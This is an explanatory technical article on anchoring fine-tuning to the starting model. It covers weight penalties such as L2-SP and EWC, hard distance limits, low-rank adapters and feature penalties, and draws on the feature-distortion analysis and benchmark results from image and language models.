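# Regularizing fine-tuning toward the starting model: penalties on weights, features and outputs

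## What does it mean to anchor fine-tuning to the starting model, and why do it?

Fine-tuning means further training a neural network that has already been trained on another, usually much larger, dataset. An engineer might take an image model pretrained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures and train it for a few more hours on satellite photographs. This fits the weights to the new examples, but the ordinary training objective doesn't reward the network for keeping its other abilities, and it often loses some of them. One remedy is to anchor the network to its *starting model*, the network as it was before this round of fine-tuning. The engineer keeps a frozen copy of the starting model and adds a term to the loss that grows as the network being trained differs more from that copy.

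A model can move away from its starting point in its weights, its activations or its output probabilities. The weights are the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Given an input, the network uses them to compute activations, also called features or representations, layer by layer. The last layer, the head, turns the final activations into logits, one score per possible output, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Unlike the weights, activations and probabilities exist only for a particular input.

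Li, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-tuning*, describe fine-tuning as the same optimization as training from scratch with different initial weights. The usual objective averages the error over the training examples and adds weight decay, a term (λ/2)‖θ‖² that pulls the weights θ toward zero. Zero is not where the pretrained network sits. So whatever keeps an ordinarily fine-tuned network near its start is incidental, such as a small learning rate or a short run. An anchored recipe makes the pull explicit:

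total loss = task loss + λ × distance(current model, starting model)

At the first step the distance is zero, so the extra term has no effect. As the weights move, the term pushes back harder, and training settles where moving further would increase the term more than it would reduce the task loss.

Penalizing distance from the starting model requires choosing whether to measure it in weights, features or outputs. L2-SP, the standard weight penalty, adds up the squared differences between the current and starting weights. A feature penalty such as LDIFS compares the two models' activations on the same inputs. An output penalty compares their probabilities or logits, as the KL penalty does in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chat models. The choice of distance within each space also matters. Squared Euclidean distance treats every coordinate alike,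 while KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, generally changes when the two distributions are swapped.

The penalties also differ in the data they need. A weight penalty needs none, but feature and output penalties need *anchor inputs*, examples that pass through both the current model and the frozen copy. These penalties don't directly constrain the network's behaviour on other inputs. The easiest anchor inputs to obtain are the fine-tuning examples themselves. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, used them when fine-tuning CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text, on satellite images. They computed their feature penalty on the satellite images alone, and the features for everyday objects and German traffic signs also stayed close to the originals.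 This result is encouraging, but the penalty's formula doesn't guarantee it.

When the penalty strength λ is zero, the method is plain fine-tuning. As λ grows without limit, a weight penalty freezes the whole network, while a feature penalty freezes only the activations it compares, on the anchor inputs. Values of λ are not comparable between penalties in different spaces, because the distances are in different units. Anchoring assumes that the starting model has something worth keeping, and a stronger penalty is not always better. Li, Chaudhari and colleagues found that penalties toward the initial model do not necessarily help when the new dataset is unlike the old one, and that plain weight decay can do as well after a better hyperparameter search.

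### Feature distortion

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) make the best-known argument that ordinary fine-tuning damages useful pretrained features. They compared full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, with *linear probing*, which freezes the network and trains only a new head. Full fine-tuning usually does better on test data that resemble the training data (in-distribution), but they found that it can do worse on data that differ from it (out-of-distribution). They explained why using a model small enough to analyse by hand.

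The model has two linear layers. A matrix B turns an input x into features Bx, and a head v turns the features into a prediction v·Bx. Pretraining supplies a good B, while v starts out random or at zero. Stack the training inputs as the rows of a matrix X, with targets Y. The squared error is ‖XBᵀv − Y‖², and its gradient with respect to B is

2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX

The X at the right-hand end is what matters. Write rᵢ for the current error on training input xᵢ. One gradient step of size η then changes the features of any input x, seen in training or not, by

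−2η · v · Σᵢ rᵢ(xᵢ·x)

The sum weights each training error by the overlap between that training input and x. If x is perpendicular to every training input, the overlaps are zero at every step, so its features never change. When an input lies partly in the span of the training data, only that part of its features changes. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change "feature distortion."

The damage comes from the head, v. Gradient descent updates v and B together, so v is fitted to the altered features of the training inputs. But the same head is also applied to features that fine-tuning left unchanged.

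In an invented example, the right answer is y = 2x₁ + 2x₂, and pretraining has produced the single feature x₁ + x₂, which is perfect up to scale. All the fine-tuning data lies on the first axis, such as the input (1, 0) with target 2. Linear probing finds a head of 2, which is correct everywhere. If we instead fine-tune all the weights, starting from a head of 0, gradient descent raises the head v and the first feature coefficient b together until their product is 2. With very small steps, v² − b² stays constant (here at −1), so training stops at b ≈ 1.60 and v ≈ 1.25. The second coefficient stays at 1, so the fine-tuned model computes 2x₁ + 1.25x₂. It is correct on the training axis, but for the input (0, 1) it outputs 1.25 instead of 2. Early stopping would not fix this, because the head rises from 0 to 1.25 without ever reaching 2.

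Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for inputs with more dimensions than the training data span. If the out-of-distribution data include directions outside that span, the error of fine-tuning has a lower bound throughout training. The bound rises with the distance between the initial head and the right one, and falls as the pretrained features get worse. To do well outside the span, the head must reach its ideal value, because fine-tuning doesn't change the features there. But the head and the in-span features change together, so a large change in the head also changes those features a lot, which causes error within the span. Linear probing avoids this by keeping the features frozen, and as the pretrained features approach perfection, the ratio of its out-of-distribution error to that of fine-tuning goes to zero. On in-distribution data, fine-tuning does better whenever the features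 are imperfect, since no head on frozen features can then fit the data exactly.

If this argument is right, training the head first and then fine-tuning everything should help. In the example above, the head would start fine-tuning at 2, where the training error is already zero, so the weights would not change. Kumar and colleagues tested this on image classifiers, mostly ResNet-50 networks, with six training datasets and ten shifted test sets.

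| Method | Average accuracy in-distribution | Average accuracy out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The out-of-distribution gap between the first two rows varies widely by dataset. On DomainNet, where the networks trained on sketches and were tested on photographs, paintings and clip art, fine-tuning scored 55.5% and probing 79.7%. Without that dataset, the average gap shrinks from about 7 points to 5. Fine-tuning did better on the two test sets built to closely imitate the training data. It also did better, 71% to 66%, when the team used a weaker pretrained network on Living-17, an animal recognition task. The theory predicts both exceptions. Using out-of-distribution data to choose the stopping point and learning rate did not close the gap (61.3% against 67.1%).

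They also measured how far the features moved. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by 0.0188 on average and those of out-of-distribution images by 0.0167. The theory correctly predicts that in-distribution features move more, but in the linear model the features of perpendicular inputs do not move at all, whereas in the real network the out-of-distribution features moved almost as much as the in-distribution ones. Training the head first had a much larger effect, cutting both movements to about 0.001. On DomainNet, it cut the in-distribution movement from 2.08 to 0.0019, and out-of-distribution accuracy rose by 25 points. The experiments therefore support the general claim, that a bad initial head makes features move a lot and that this hurts out-of-distribution accuracy, better than they support the exact geometry.

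In a smaller test in the appendix, Kumar and colleagues tried an explicit anchor on one dataset, Living-17. Penalizing distance from the pretrained weights raised out-of-distribution accuracy from 77.7% to 80.0%, compared with 82.6% for training the head first. They call for a more extensive study.

These results date from 2022, and later work has extended and qualified them. In *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, Tomihari and Sato (2024) extended the analysis to Transformers using the neural tangent kernel (NTK), an approximation that treats the network as linear in its weights near the starting point. A learned similarity between inputs replaces the overlap xᵢ·x, and the earlier result about unmoved features is a special case. They also found a second reason why training the head first protects features. Probing makes the head's weights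 large, so a small change in features produces a big change in logits, and the features need to move less to fit the data. The larger weights also worsen calibration, meaning that the predicted probabilities match the true ones less closely, but a simple rescaling of the logits can correct this.

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) report a contrary result in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned a vision transformer on one DomainNet domain at a time and tested it on the others. Out-of-distribution robustness closely tracked ordinary accuracy, with no trade-off between the two, whereas Kumar and colleagues had found that full fine-tuning on average improves ordinary accuracy but reduces robustness. The starting model may explain the difference. Li and colleagues used a model pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a large labelled photo collection. Kumar and colleagues used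 CLIP for DomainNet because they thought ImageNet features were too weak for that dataset and did not expect probing to win with them. If so, the two results are compatible, though nobody seems to have run the comparison that would settle it.

Training the head first has become a standard remedy, and *Proxy-FDA* (2025) lists it as one. *FACT* (2026) still uses the original gradient argument to choose which examples to label, though it calls the linear analysis a simplification. But the remedy does not preserve everything. Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ten tasks in turn and checked what it could still recognize from the others. In all ten cases, the average loss was smaller with the head trained first than with a head built from CLIP's own text descriptions, but it still ranged from 0.1 points after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 to 8.7 after SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Training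 the head first is also a fix for a badly initialized new head, and a language model normally keeps its old output layer during fine-tuning. A penalty can be used whether the output layer is new or old.

### Measuring what has changed

Mukhoti and colleagues measured those losses with linear probes. Linear probing is also a method for training a classifier for use, but here it tests whether some piece of information can be read off a network's activations. The researcher freezes the network, records its activations on labelled examples, fits a linear classifier or regression to them, and scores it on held-out examples. The target need not be a class label. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of robot control models, fits probes for the 3D positions of the robot's wrist and of the object it handles. It assigns each episode entirely to either the fitting set or the held-out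 set, so that nearly identical frames cannot end up in both.

Mukhoti and colleagues define *concept forgetting* as a drop in probe accuracy, from the starting model to the fine-tuned one, on a dataset other than the fine-tuning set. They fit a probe instead of testing CLIP's ready-made classifier because that classifier's weights are the text encoder's representations of the class names. It stops working if fine-tuning shifts the image features out of line with the text encoder. The classes may still be perfectly separable in the shifted features, in which case a newly fitted probe can distinguish them.

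Unlike a probe, which needs labels and covers one concept at a time, a similarity index needs no labels. It takes two tables of activations for the same n examples, X from one network and Y from the other, with each column centred on zero, and returns a single number. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) compares the main indexes according to which transformations leave this number unchanged.

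Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted combination of the columns of X and another of the columns of Y that correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is the average of these correlations or of their squares. Because CCA can weight the columns in any way, applying an invertible linear transformation to the activations doesn't change the score. Kornblith and colleagues show that when a layer has at least as many units as there are examples, any index with this invariance gives the same score whatever the networks have learned, because a linear map can generally turn any set of activations into any other. A layer with 4,000 units therefore needs more than 4,000 examples for the score to be informative.

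Centered kernel alignment (CKA), the index they propose instead, compares how each network arranges the examples relative to one another. For each network, take the dot product between the activations of every pair of examples, which gives an n × n table. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, and in its linear form it equals

‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. It runs from 0 to 1. Rotating the activations leaves all the dot products as they were, and multiplying all activations by one constant cancels out of the fraction. Stretching some features more than others does change the score. Kornblith and colleagues want it to, because the large directions in activation space tend to recur across networks trained from different random starts, and gradient descent itself is sensitive to scale.

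| Change to the activations | Squared distance | Linear CKA | CCA | Refitted linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | changes | same | same | same |
| Multiplying everything by one constant | changes | same | same | same |
| Stretching features unequally, or any other invertible linear map | changes | changes | same | same |

The last column applies to probes trained without regularization, such as the least-squares fits in the robot study. Regularized probes have more difficulty reading concepts encoded in directions along which the features vary very little.

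CKA's sensitivity to scale can also mislead. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that duplicating or rescaling a feature changes the raw score even when the underlying information is the same. It adds that a score computed on a finite sample is evidence only about the inputs in that sample. Anchor inputs have the same weakness, because two networks can agree on every photograph in a test set and still differ on X-rays.

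### Activations, concepts and behaviour

These measures disagree because one might want a fine-tuned network to keep different things. The strictest requirement is that every unit give the same activation as before for the same input. Squared distance measures departures from this, and a feature penalty like LDIFS penalizes them. This requirement is useful when another component depends on the exact activations, as CLIP's text encoder does. For other purposes it may be needlessly strict, since it penalizes a rotation that would not lower a probe's accuracy.

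A looser aim is to keep concepts linearly readable. The activations may rotate or stretch as long as some linear classifier can still separate cats from dogs, or one traffic sign from another. This aim suits a network that someone will later fine-tune again or fit with a new head, and it is what Mukhoti and colleagues mean by preserved knowledge.

The third is behaviour, meaning the network's outputs. Behaviour can stay fixed while the activations change greatly. For example, multiplying a layer's activations by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse leaves every output the same. Behaviour can also change while the activations stay fixed. Linear probing gives the network a new head, which completely changes its answers but leaves every activation below the head as it was after pretraining.

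## How does a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights work?

With θ for the current weights and θ₀ for the starting weights, training with L2-SP minimizes

task loss + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²

The name comes from Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, where SP stands for "starting point." Ordinary weight decay is the same formula with zero in place of θ₀. With learning rate η and task gradient g, one step of plain gradient descent is

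L2-SP: θ ← θ − ηg − ηλ(θ − θ₀)

weight decay: θ ← θ − ηg − ηλθ

Weight decay moves every nonzero weight off its pretrained value from the first step, before L2-SP exerts any pull. If the task gradient were zero, L2-SP would multiply the gap between the weights and their pretrained values θ₀ by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the penalty strength, so the pull takes about 1/(ηλ) steps to have much effect.

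To see where training settles, Li, Grandvalet and Davoine approximate the task loss near its minimum θ* by a quadratic bowl. Along a direction in which the bowl has curvature h, L2-SP ends at

h/(h + λ) · θ* + λ/(h + λ) · θ₀

With λ = 0.1, the weights move 99% of the way from θ₀ to the task's optimum along a direction of curvature 10, but only 9% of the way along one of curvature 0.01. Weight decay gives the same mixture with zero in place of θ₀. So where the new data barely constrain the weights, L2-SP keeps them near their pretrained values, while weight decay pulls them toward zero. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that image-reconstruction networks fine-tuned on one part of an image at a time forgot more when weight decay was added during fine-tuning. It suggests this happened because the easiest way to shrink the weights was to degrade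 the parts of the image missing from the current training data.

L2-SP also has a Bayesian reading. Suppose that, before seeing the new data, we believe that each weight lies near its starting value, with independent Gaussian errors of variance σ². Multiplying this prior by the likelihood of the data and taking the negative logarithm gives

−log p(data | θ) + ‖θ − θ₀‖²/(2σ²) + constant

The L2-SP penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on the pretrained weights with variance σ², where λ = 1/σ², or 1/(Nσ²) if the task loss is averaged over N examples. Weight decay corresponds to a prior centred on zero, which is an odd assumption for a pretrained network.

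A new output layer needs separate treatment. A classifier for 1,000 everyday categories has the wrong number of outputs for 120 dog breeds, so the engineer replaces its last layer with a randomly initialized one. Anchoring that layer to its starting values would only preserve noise. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine therefore pull the new layer v toward zero with a coefficient of its own:

(λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² + (μ/2)‖v‖²

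Here θ covers only the inherited layers. Cross-validation consistently selected μ = 0.01. The penalty limits how far the inherited layers move, but the problem that Kumar and colleagues described remains, because a random head still sends misleading gradients into those layers.

### Adam changes the pull

All of this assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam also rescales the penalty's pull toward the pretrained weights.

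If λ = 1 and two weights have each moved 0.01 from their starting values, the penalty's gradient is 0.01 for both. If the first weight has task gradients of around 1, Adam turns the penalty's gradient into a step of about 0.01η. If the second has task gradients of around 0.001, the penalty dominates the running estimate of gradient size that Adam divides by, and the step back is about η, a hundred times larger. Doubling λ would hardly change the second step, because that estimate would double as well. With Adam, the penalty therefore constrains the weights that the new task barely uses much more strongly than the others, even though the L2-SP formula penalizes equal distances equally.

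The remedy is to apply −ηλ(θ − θ₀) after the Adam step, so that Adam doesn't rescale it. AdamW, a common variant of Adam, does this for ordinary weight decay. An engineer who adds L2-SP to AdamW should also check that AdamW's built-in decay, which pulls the weights toward zero, is off. If both are on with equal coefficients, the two pulls balance at half the pretrained weights.

### Giving weights different amounts of freedom

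L1-SP replaces the squared distance with λ Σ|θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ|. This penalty pulls each weight back with the same strength λ however close it is to its starting value, so a weight moves away from that value only if the task gradient exceeds λ. In principle, this freezes many weights exactly and lets a few move. In the 2018 experiments, L1-SP did rather poorly, and in one setting it did worse than plain weight decay. Its gradient jumps at θ₀, where training begins, and stochastic gradient descent handles such jumps badly. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine smoothed the penalty, but some instability remained, so the poor results may be due as much to the optimizer as to the penalty itself.

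Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017 for networks that learn several tasks in sequence, gives each weight its own stiffness:

(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)²

Fᵢ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. To estimate it, one runs the starting model on inputs from the old task, samples outputs from its own predictions, and averages the squared derivative of their log-probability with respect to the weight θᵢ. When Fᵢ is large, a small change to θᵢ alters the old predictions a lot.

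Suppose two weights started at 1.0 and are now 1.2. The task gradient is −0.5 for both, so gradient descent on the new task would increase them further. Let η = 0.1 and λ = 2. The two Fisher values are chosen to average 1 so that EWC has the same average penalty coefficient as L2-SP.

| Penalty and weight | Fᵢ | Penalty gradient | Total gradient | Value after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2-SP, either weight | 1 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 1.210 |
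| EWC, important weight | 1.9 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 1.174 |
| EWC, unimportant weight | 0.1 | 0.04 | −0.46 | 1.246 |

With L2-SP, both weights keep moving slowly away from their starting values. EWC pulls the important weight back toward its start and barely restrains the other. If the task gradient stayed at −0.5, L2-SP would stop each weight 0.25 from its start, while EWC would stop the important weight 0.13 away and the unimportant one 2.5 away.

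The usual justification for the penalty is Bayesian. As *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, what the network learned from the old task becomes the prior for the new one, and EWC approximates that prior with a Gaussian centred on the old weights, using the Fisher matrix as its precision (the inverse of its covariance). Keeping only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix ignores interactions between weights, but the full matrix for a model with a billion weights would have 10¹⁸ entries.

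Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, starts instead from what training should preserve. Let Δ = θ − θ₀, and let gₖ be the gradient of the loss on old example k. To first order, moving by Δ changes that loss by gₖ·Δ. Squaring these changes and adding them up gives

Σₖ(gₖ·Δ)² = Δᵀ(Σₖ gₖgₖᵀ)Δ

The matrix in the middle is, up to a constant, the empirical Fisher, a common variant of the Fisher matrix that uses the true labels instead of sampled ones. EWC with this matrix therefore penalizes any change in the loss on each old example, including an improvement. The penalty protects internal representations only to the extent that those losses depend on them.

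EWC therefore needs old data or a substitute, but people who fine-tune a language model seldom have its pretraining corpus. *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2* (2025) estimates the Fisher for Google's Gemma2 from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The choice of data determines which knowledge the penalty protects. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) avoids calculating the Fisher separately by reusing the squared gradients that an optimizer such as Adam accumulates during training. In three continual-learning set-ups, this worked slightly better than using the Fisher, and both methods did significantly better than penalizing all weights equally. But someone who downloads only a model's final weights doesn't have those accumulated gradients.

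### A hard limit instead of a pull

A penalty makes distance costly but never forbids it. Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020), in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, set a maximum distance γ for each layer and enforce it after every optimizer step. If the new weights Ŵ lie outside the ball of radius γ around the starting weights W₀, the method moves them straight back to its surface:

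W = W₀ + (Ŵ − W₀) / max(1, ‖Ŵ − W₀‖/γ)

For example, with γ = 0.4 and a distance of 0.5, this multiplies the layer's whole displacement by 0.8. A layer inside the ball is not pulled toward its pretrained weights. A second version limits the sum of absolute changes in each row of the weight matrix, so that no unit's incoming weights can change too much.

For linear models, a penalty and a hard limit are interchangeable, because each radius corresponds to some λ with the same solution. Gouk and colleagues argue that this equivalence fails for deep networks, and found that the hard limit worked better. They fine-tuned a ResNet-101 image network on seven datasets. On Aircraft, where the task is to tell aircraft models apart, accuracy was 51.8% without regularization, 60.2% with L2-SP, 69.6% with the Euclidean ball and 72.0% with the row limit. L2-SP beat both hard limits only on Caltech.

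There are two reasons to discount the size of this gap. First, Gouk and colleagues trained everything with Adam and put the penalties in the loss, so Adam would have rescaled L2-SP's pull but not the projection. Second, their baseline reached only 52%, whereas Li, Chaudhari and colleagues reached about 87% on Aircraft with plain weight decay after a hyperparameter search. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but a gain over a weak baseline may not carry over to a well-tuned one. A hard limit still has the advantage of capping the distance from the pretrained weights whatever the optimizer does.

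### The dispute over image classifiers

Li, Grandvalet and Davoine originally argued for L2-SP with experiments on ResNet-101 networks pretrained on ImageNet or on Places 365, a collection of scenes. They fine-tuned the networks on indoor scenes, dog breeds and Caltech 256, a set of general object categories, with 30 to 100 training images per class. They chose the penalty strengths by cross-validation and repeated each final run five times. To measure forgetting, they put the original output layer back on the fine-tuned network and tested it on the old task without retraining.

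| Target dataset | New-task accuracy: weight decay | New-task accuracy: L2-SP | New-task accuracy: Fisher-weighted | Old-task loss in points: weight decay | Old-task loss: L2-SP | Old-task loss: Fisher-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Indoors 67 | 79.6% | 84.2% | 84.0% | 24.1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Stanford Dogs 120 | 81.4% | 85.1% | 85.1% | 14.1 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Caltech 256, 30 per class | 81.5% | 83.5% | 83.3% | 15.4 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
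| Caltech 256, 60 per class | 85.3% | 86.4% | 86.0% | 16.9 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

L2-SP improved performance on the new task and greatly reduced forgetting of the old one. Fisher weighting gave no further improvement on the new task but preserved about half a point more on the old one. The penalty also beat weight decay combined with freezing early layers, regardless of how many layers were frozen, and it added less than 1% to the computation of a training step.

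They also fitted each unit's activation after fine-tuning on dog images to its activation before. With L2-SP, the R² of these fits was close to 1 in the first layers and still around 0.6 in the deepest. With weight decay, it fell much lower. So a penalty on weights alone kept individual units doing roughly what they had done before, though less so in deeper layers. But because weight decay pulls the weights toward zero, this comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the anchor from the harm of the decay.

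Li, Chaudhari and colleagues challenged the new-task gains two years later. The original target datasets all resembled the pretraining data, so they added datasets of birds, cars, flowers and aircraft, and gave L2-SP and weight decay the same hyperparameter search. L2-SP's advantage was 2.9 points on dogs and 1.2 on indoor scenes, but only 0.2 to 0.5 on birds, flowers and cars. On aircraft, weight decay was 0.3 ahead. Their conclusion about dissimilar data is stronger than these results support, since L2-SP still had the lower error on six of the seven datasets. Similarity also doesn't fully explain the size of the advantage, which was about the same on Caltech, a dataset that overlaps heavily with ImageNet, as on cars.

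They also proposed a different explanation for the gains. These networks use batch normalization, which rescales activations so that multiplying the weights before it by a constant leaves the output unchanged. Weight decay shrinks those weights, which doesn't itself change what the network computes but makes later gradient steps larger relative to the weights. This raises the effective learning rate, while L2-SP keeps it steadier. If the gains on similar data come from a low effective learning rate, lowering the learning rate under weight decay should recover much of the benefit. The best learning rates they found for weight decay were indeed mostly lower than those for L2-SP. They add that on dogs the L2-SP term grew a lot early in training, which they take as a sign that closeness to the pretrained weights may not be what matters. That is weak evidence, because the distance part of the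 term starts at zero and can only grow.

Plested, Shen and Gedeon (2021), in *Rethinking binary hyperparameters for deep transfer learning for image classification*, looked for a better predictor of when L2-SP helps than similarity between the source and target datasets. They compared a classifier on frozen pretrained features with a network trained from scratch. Frozen features were more accurate on Caltech (83% against 67%) and on a texture dataset (75% against 67%), but much less accurate on cars (64% against 93%) and aircraft (60% against 89%). L2-SP on all inherited layers gained about a point over weight decay on the first two datasets and lost 0.2 and 0.5 points on the others. This suggests that L2-SP helps when frozen features beat training from scratch, even on the texture dataset, which was chosen for being unlike ImageNet. The pattern comes from only four datasets, and resetting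 an extra block of layers helped on textures at least as much as L2-SP did. Still, it fits the Bayesian interpretation, in which a prior centred on the pretrained weights helps when good solutions lie near them.

### Low-rank adapters

Many people who fine-tune language models restrict the weight change without adding a penalty. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each chosen weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

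W = W₀ + AB

If W₀ is 4,096 × 4,096 and the rank is 64, then A is 4,096 × 64 and B is 64 × 4,096. Together they have about 524,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. One of the two normally starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the starting model.

The rank limits the number of independent directions in which the matrix can change, but not the size of the change, AB. L2-SP instead allows change in every direction and penalizes its size.

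With low-rank adapters, ordinary weight decay pulls A and B toward zero, which pulls AB toward zero and therefore W toward the starting weights W₀. Among all the ways of factoring a given change into A and B, the smallest possible value of (‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)/2 is the sum of that change's singular values. Decay on the adapters therefore favours changes of even lower rank, whereas L2-SP penalizes the sum of the squared singular values and has no such preference. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) combines low-rank adapters with EWC for a series of tasks.

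### Anchored language models

Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, compared these methods on two small language models. They fine-tuned on 395,000 mathematics problems, then tested the models on GSM8K (school mathematics) and on abilities that the training didn't target. The results for Meta's Llama 3.2 3B were:

| Method | GSM8K | Commonsense | MMLU | MBPP (programming) |
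|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.0% | 54.5% | 54.3% | 38.0% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 67.0% | 50.7% | 45.3% | 17.8% |
| L2 penalty toward the start | 66.9% | 53.6% | 51.3% | 33.6% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 63.8% | 53.1% | 51.0% | 34.0% |
| Average of starting and fine-tuned weights | 57.0% | 54.5% | 53.3% | 34.6% |

The penalty recovered most of the lost programming ability and two thirds of the lost MMLU score, with almost no loss in mathematics. LoRA preserved about as much but learned less. On Gemma 2 2B, the penalty again reduced the GSM8K score only slightly, from 63.4% to 62.9%. LoRA scored below even standard fine-tuning on MMLU, so restricting the rank evidently doesn't always prevent forgetting.

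The quadratic analysis suggests why averaging the weights lowers the mathematics score by ten points while the penalty barely lowers it. Averaging moves the model halfway back to the pretrained weights in every direction, whereas the penalty moves it back mainly in directions where the task loss is flat.

The same penalty did much worse in their image experiments. A ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy fell from 79.0% to 36.9% with standard fine-tuning and to 44.8% with the penalty, whereas L2-SP networks lost only 4 or 5 points in 2018. The two teams used different target datasets and training recipes and tuned their penalties separately, and how much a weight penalty preserves depends heavily on such choices.

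These scores measure outputs. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how an anchor affects internal representations. They pretrained small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that omitted some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the omitted rules, but their activations still represented each one as equivalent to the retained rules with the same meaning. This equivalence disappeared only after orders of magnitude more training.

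Luo and colleagues attribute the slow degradation of the representations to noise. A steady gradient moves a weight by about ηt in t Adam steps, while random updates move it by only about η√t, so noise takes much longer to do damage. In line with this, the time until the behaviour disappeared scaled with 1/η, and the time until the representations degraded scaled with 1/η².

They then added a pull toward the starting weights, applied outside Adam. The models dropped the deleted rules as quickly as before, but drifted less afterward, and the pull could preserve the representations altogether. Strong enough weight decay toward zero destroyed the representations sooner, after about 1/(ηλ) steps. A random-walk calculation shows why a weak pull toward the starting weights is enough. If each step adds independent noise of size η and the pull removes a fraction ηλ of the displacement, the spread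 levels off near √(η/2λ) instead of continuing to grow.

In these models, the weight penalty constrained the internal representations while the outputs changed freely, though a large enough λ would block the change in behaviour too. The result comes from an artificial grammar, but Luo and colleagues found the same two timescales in a model pretrained on English and French text, which makes it more plausible that the penalty would work similarly on natural language.

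## How does a penalty on internal features work?

A weight penalty holds activations in place only as a side effect of holding the weights in place. A feature penalty measures the activations directly. At each training step, the engineer passes a batch of anchor inputs through both the network being trained and the frozen copy of the starting model, records the activations at certain layers, and adds the squared differences to the loss:

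task loss + λ · (1/n) Σₓ Σₗ ‖hₗ(x) − hₗ⁰(x)‖²

Here hₗ(x) is the current model's activation vector at layer l for input x, hₗ⁰(x) is the starting model's, and n is the number of anchor inputs in the batch. The starting model's activations are fixed targets, and training changes only the current model's weights.

For small movements, this penalty resembles EWC. If the weights have moved by Δ, the activations have changed by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) holds the derivative of every compared activation with respect to every weight. The penalty is then roughly

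λ · Δᵀ[(1/n) Σₓ J(x)ᵀJ(x)]Δ

The matrix in the middle has the same role as the Fisher matrix, but it measures how strongly the weights affect activations on the anchor inputs. A weight that barely affects these activations can move far with almost no penalty, whereas L2-SP penalizes the same movement equally for every weight. A feature penalty also recomputes the activations at every step, so it stays accurate when the weights have moved too far for the approximation to hold.

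A feature penalty also prevents the feature distortion in the earlier two-axis example, where plain fine-tuning ended with a first feature coefficient b of 1.60 and a head v of 1.25 instead of the correct 1 and 2. If the engineer uses the training input (1, 0) as the anchor input, the loss becomes (vb − 2)² + λ(b − 1)². Both terms are zero only at b = 1 and v = 2, so training settles there for any positive λ, and the model is right on both axes. L2-SP would work equally well here, since the feature of (1, 0) is the weight b. The two penalties differ when inputs vary in size or when several weights combine. Changing the anchor input to (10, 0), for example, would make the feature penalty for the same change in b a hundred times larger but would not affect the L2-SP penalty.

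### Layers, tokens, scale and memory

A penalty on the features at one layer sends gradients to that layer and the layers below it. It does not constrain the layers above, including the head. A penalty on only the last layer's features reaches every layer below the head, but the earlier layers can still change in any way that leaves the final features the same on the anchor inputs. Comparing features at several depths rules out some of those changes.

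A transformer layer produces one activation vector for each token, which is a piece of text or a patch of an image. The strictest penalty compares each token's vector in the fine-tuned model with the same token's vector in the starting model. Averaging the vectors over tokens first takes less compute, but changes at different positions can then cancel out. Either way, both models must receive the same text, or the same crop of the same photograph, so that their tokens correspond.

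The scale of the activations matters as much as the choice of layer. Suppose an early layer's activation vector has length 10, a later layer's has length 100, and fine-tuning changes each by a tenth of its length. The squared distances are 1 and 100, so the later layer accounts for almost all of an unnormalised penalty. The same imbalance occurs within layers in many transformers, because a few coordinates take values far larger than the rest. Dividing each layer's vector by its length fixes the imbalance between layers. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 − 2cos φ, where φ is the angle between them, so no layer can contribute more than 4. But the large coordinates still dominate within each layer. Dividing every coordinate by its own standard deviation would fix that too, but it would give coordinates that carry mostly noise the same weight as useful ones.

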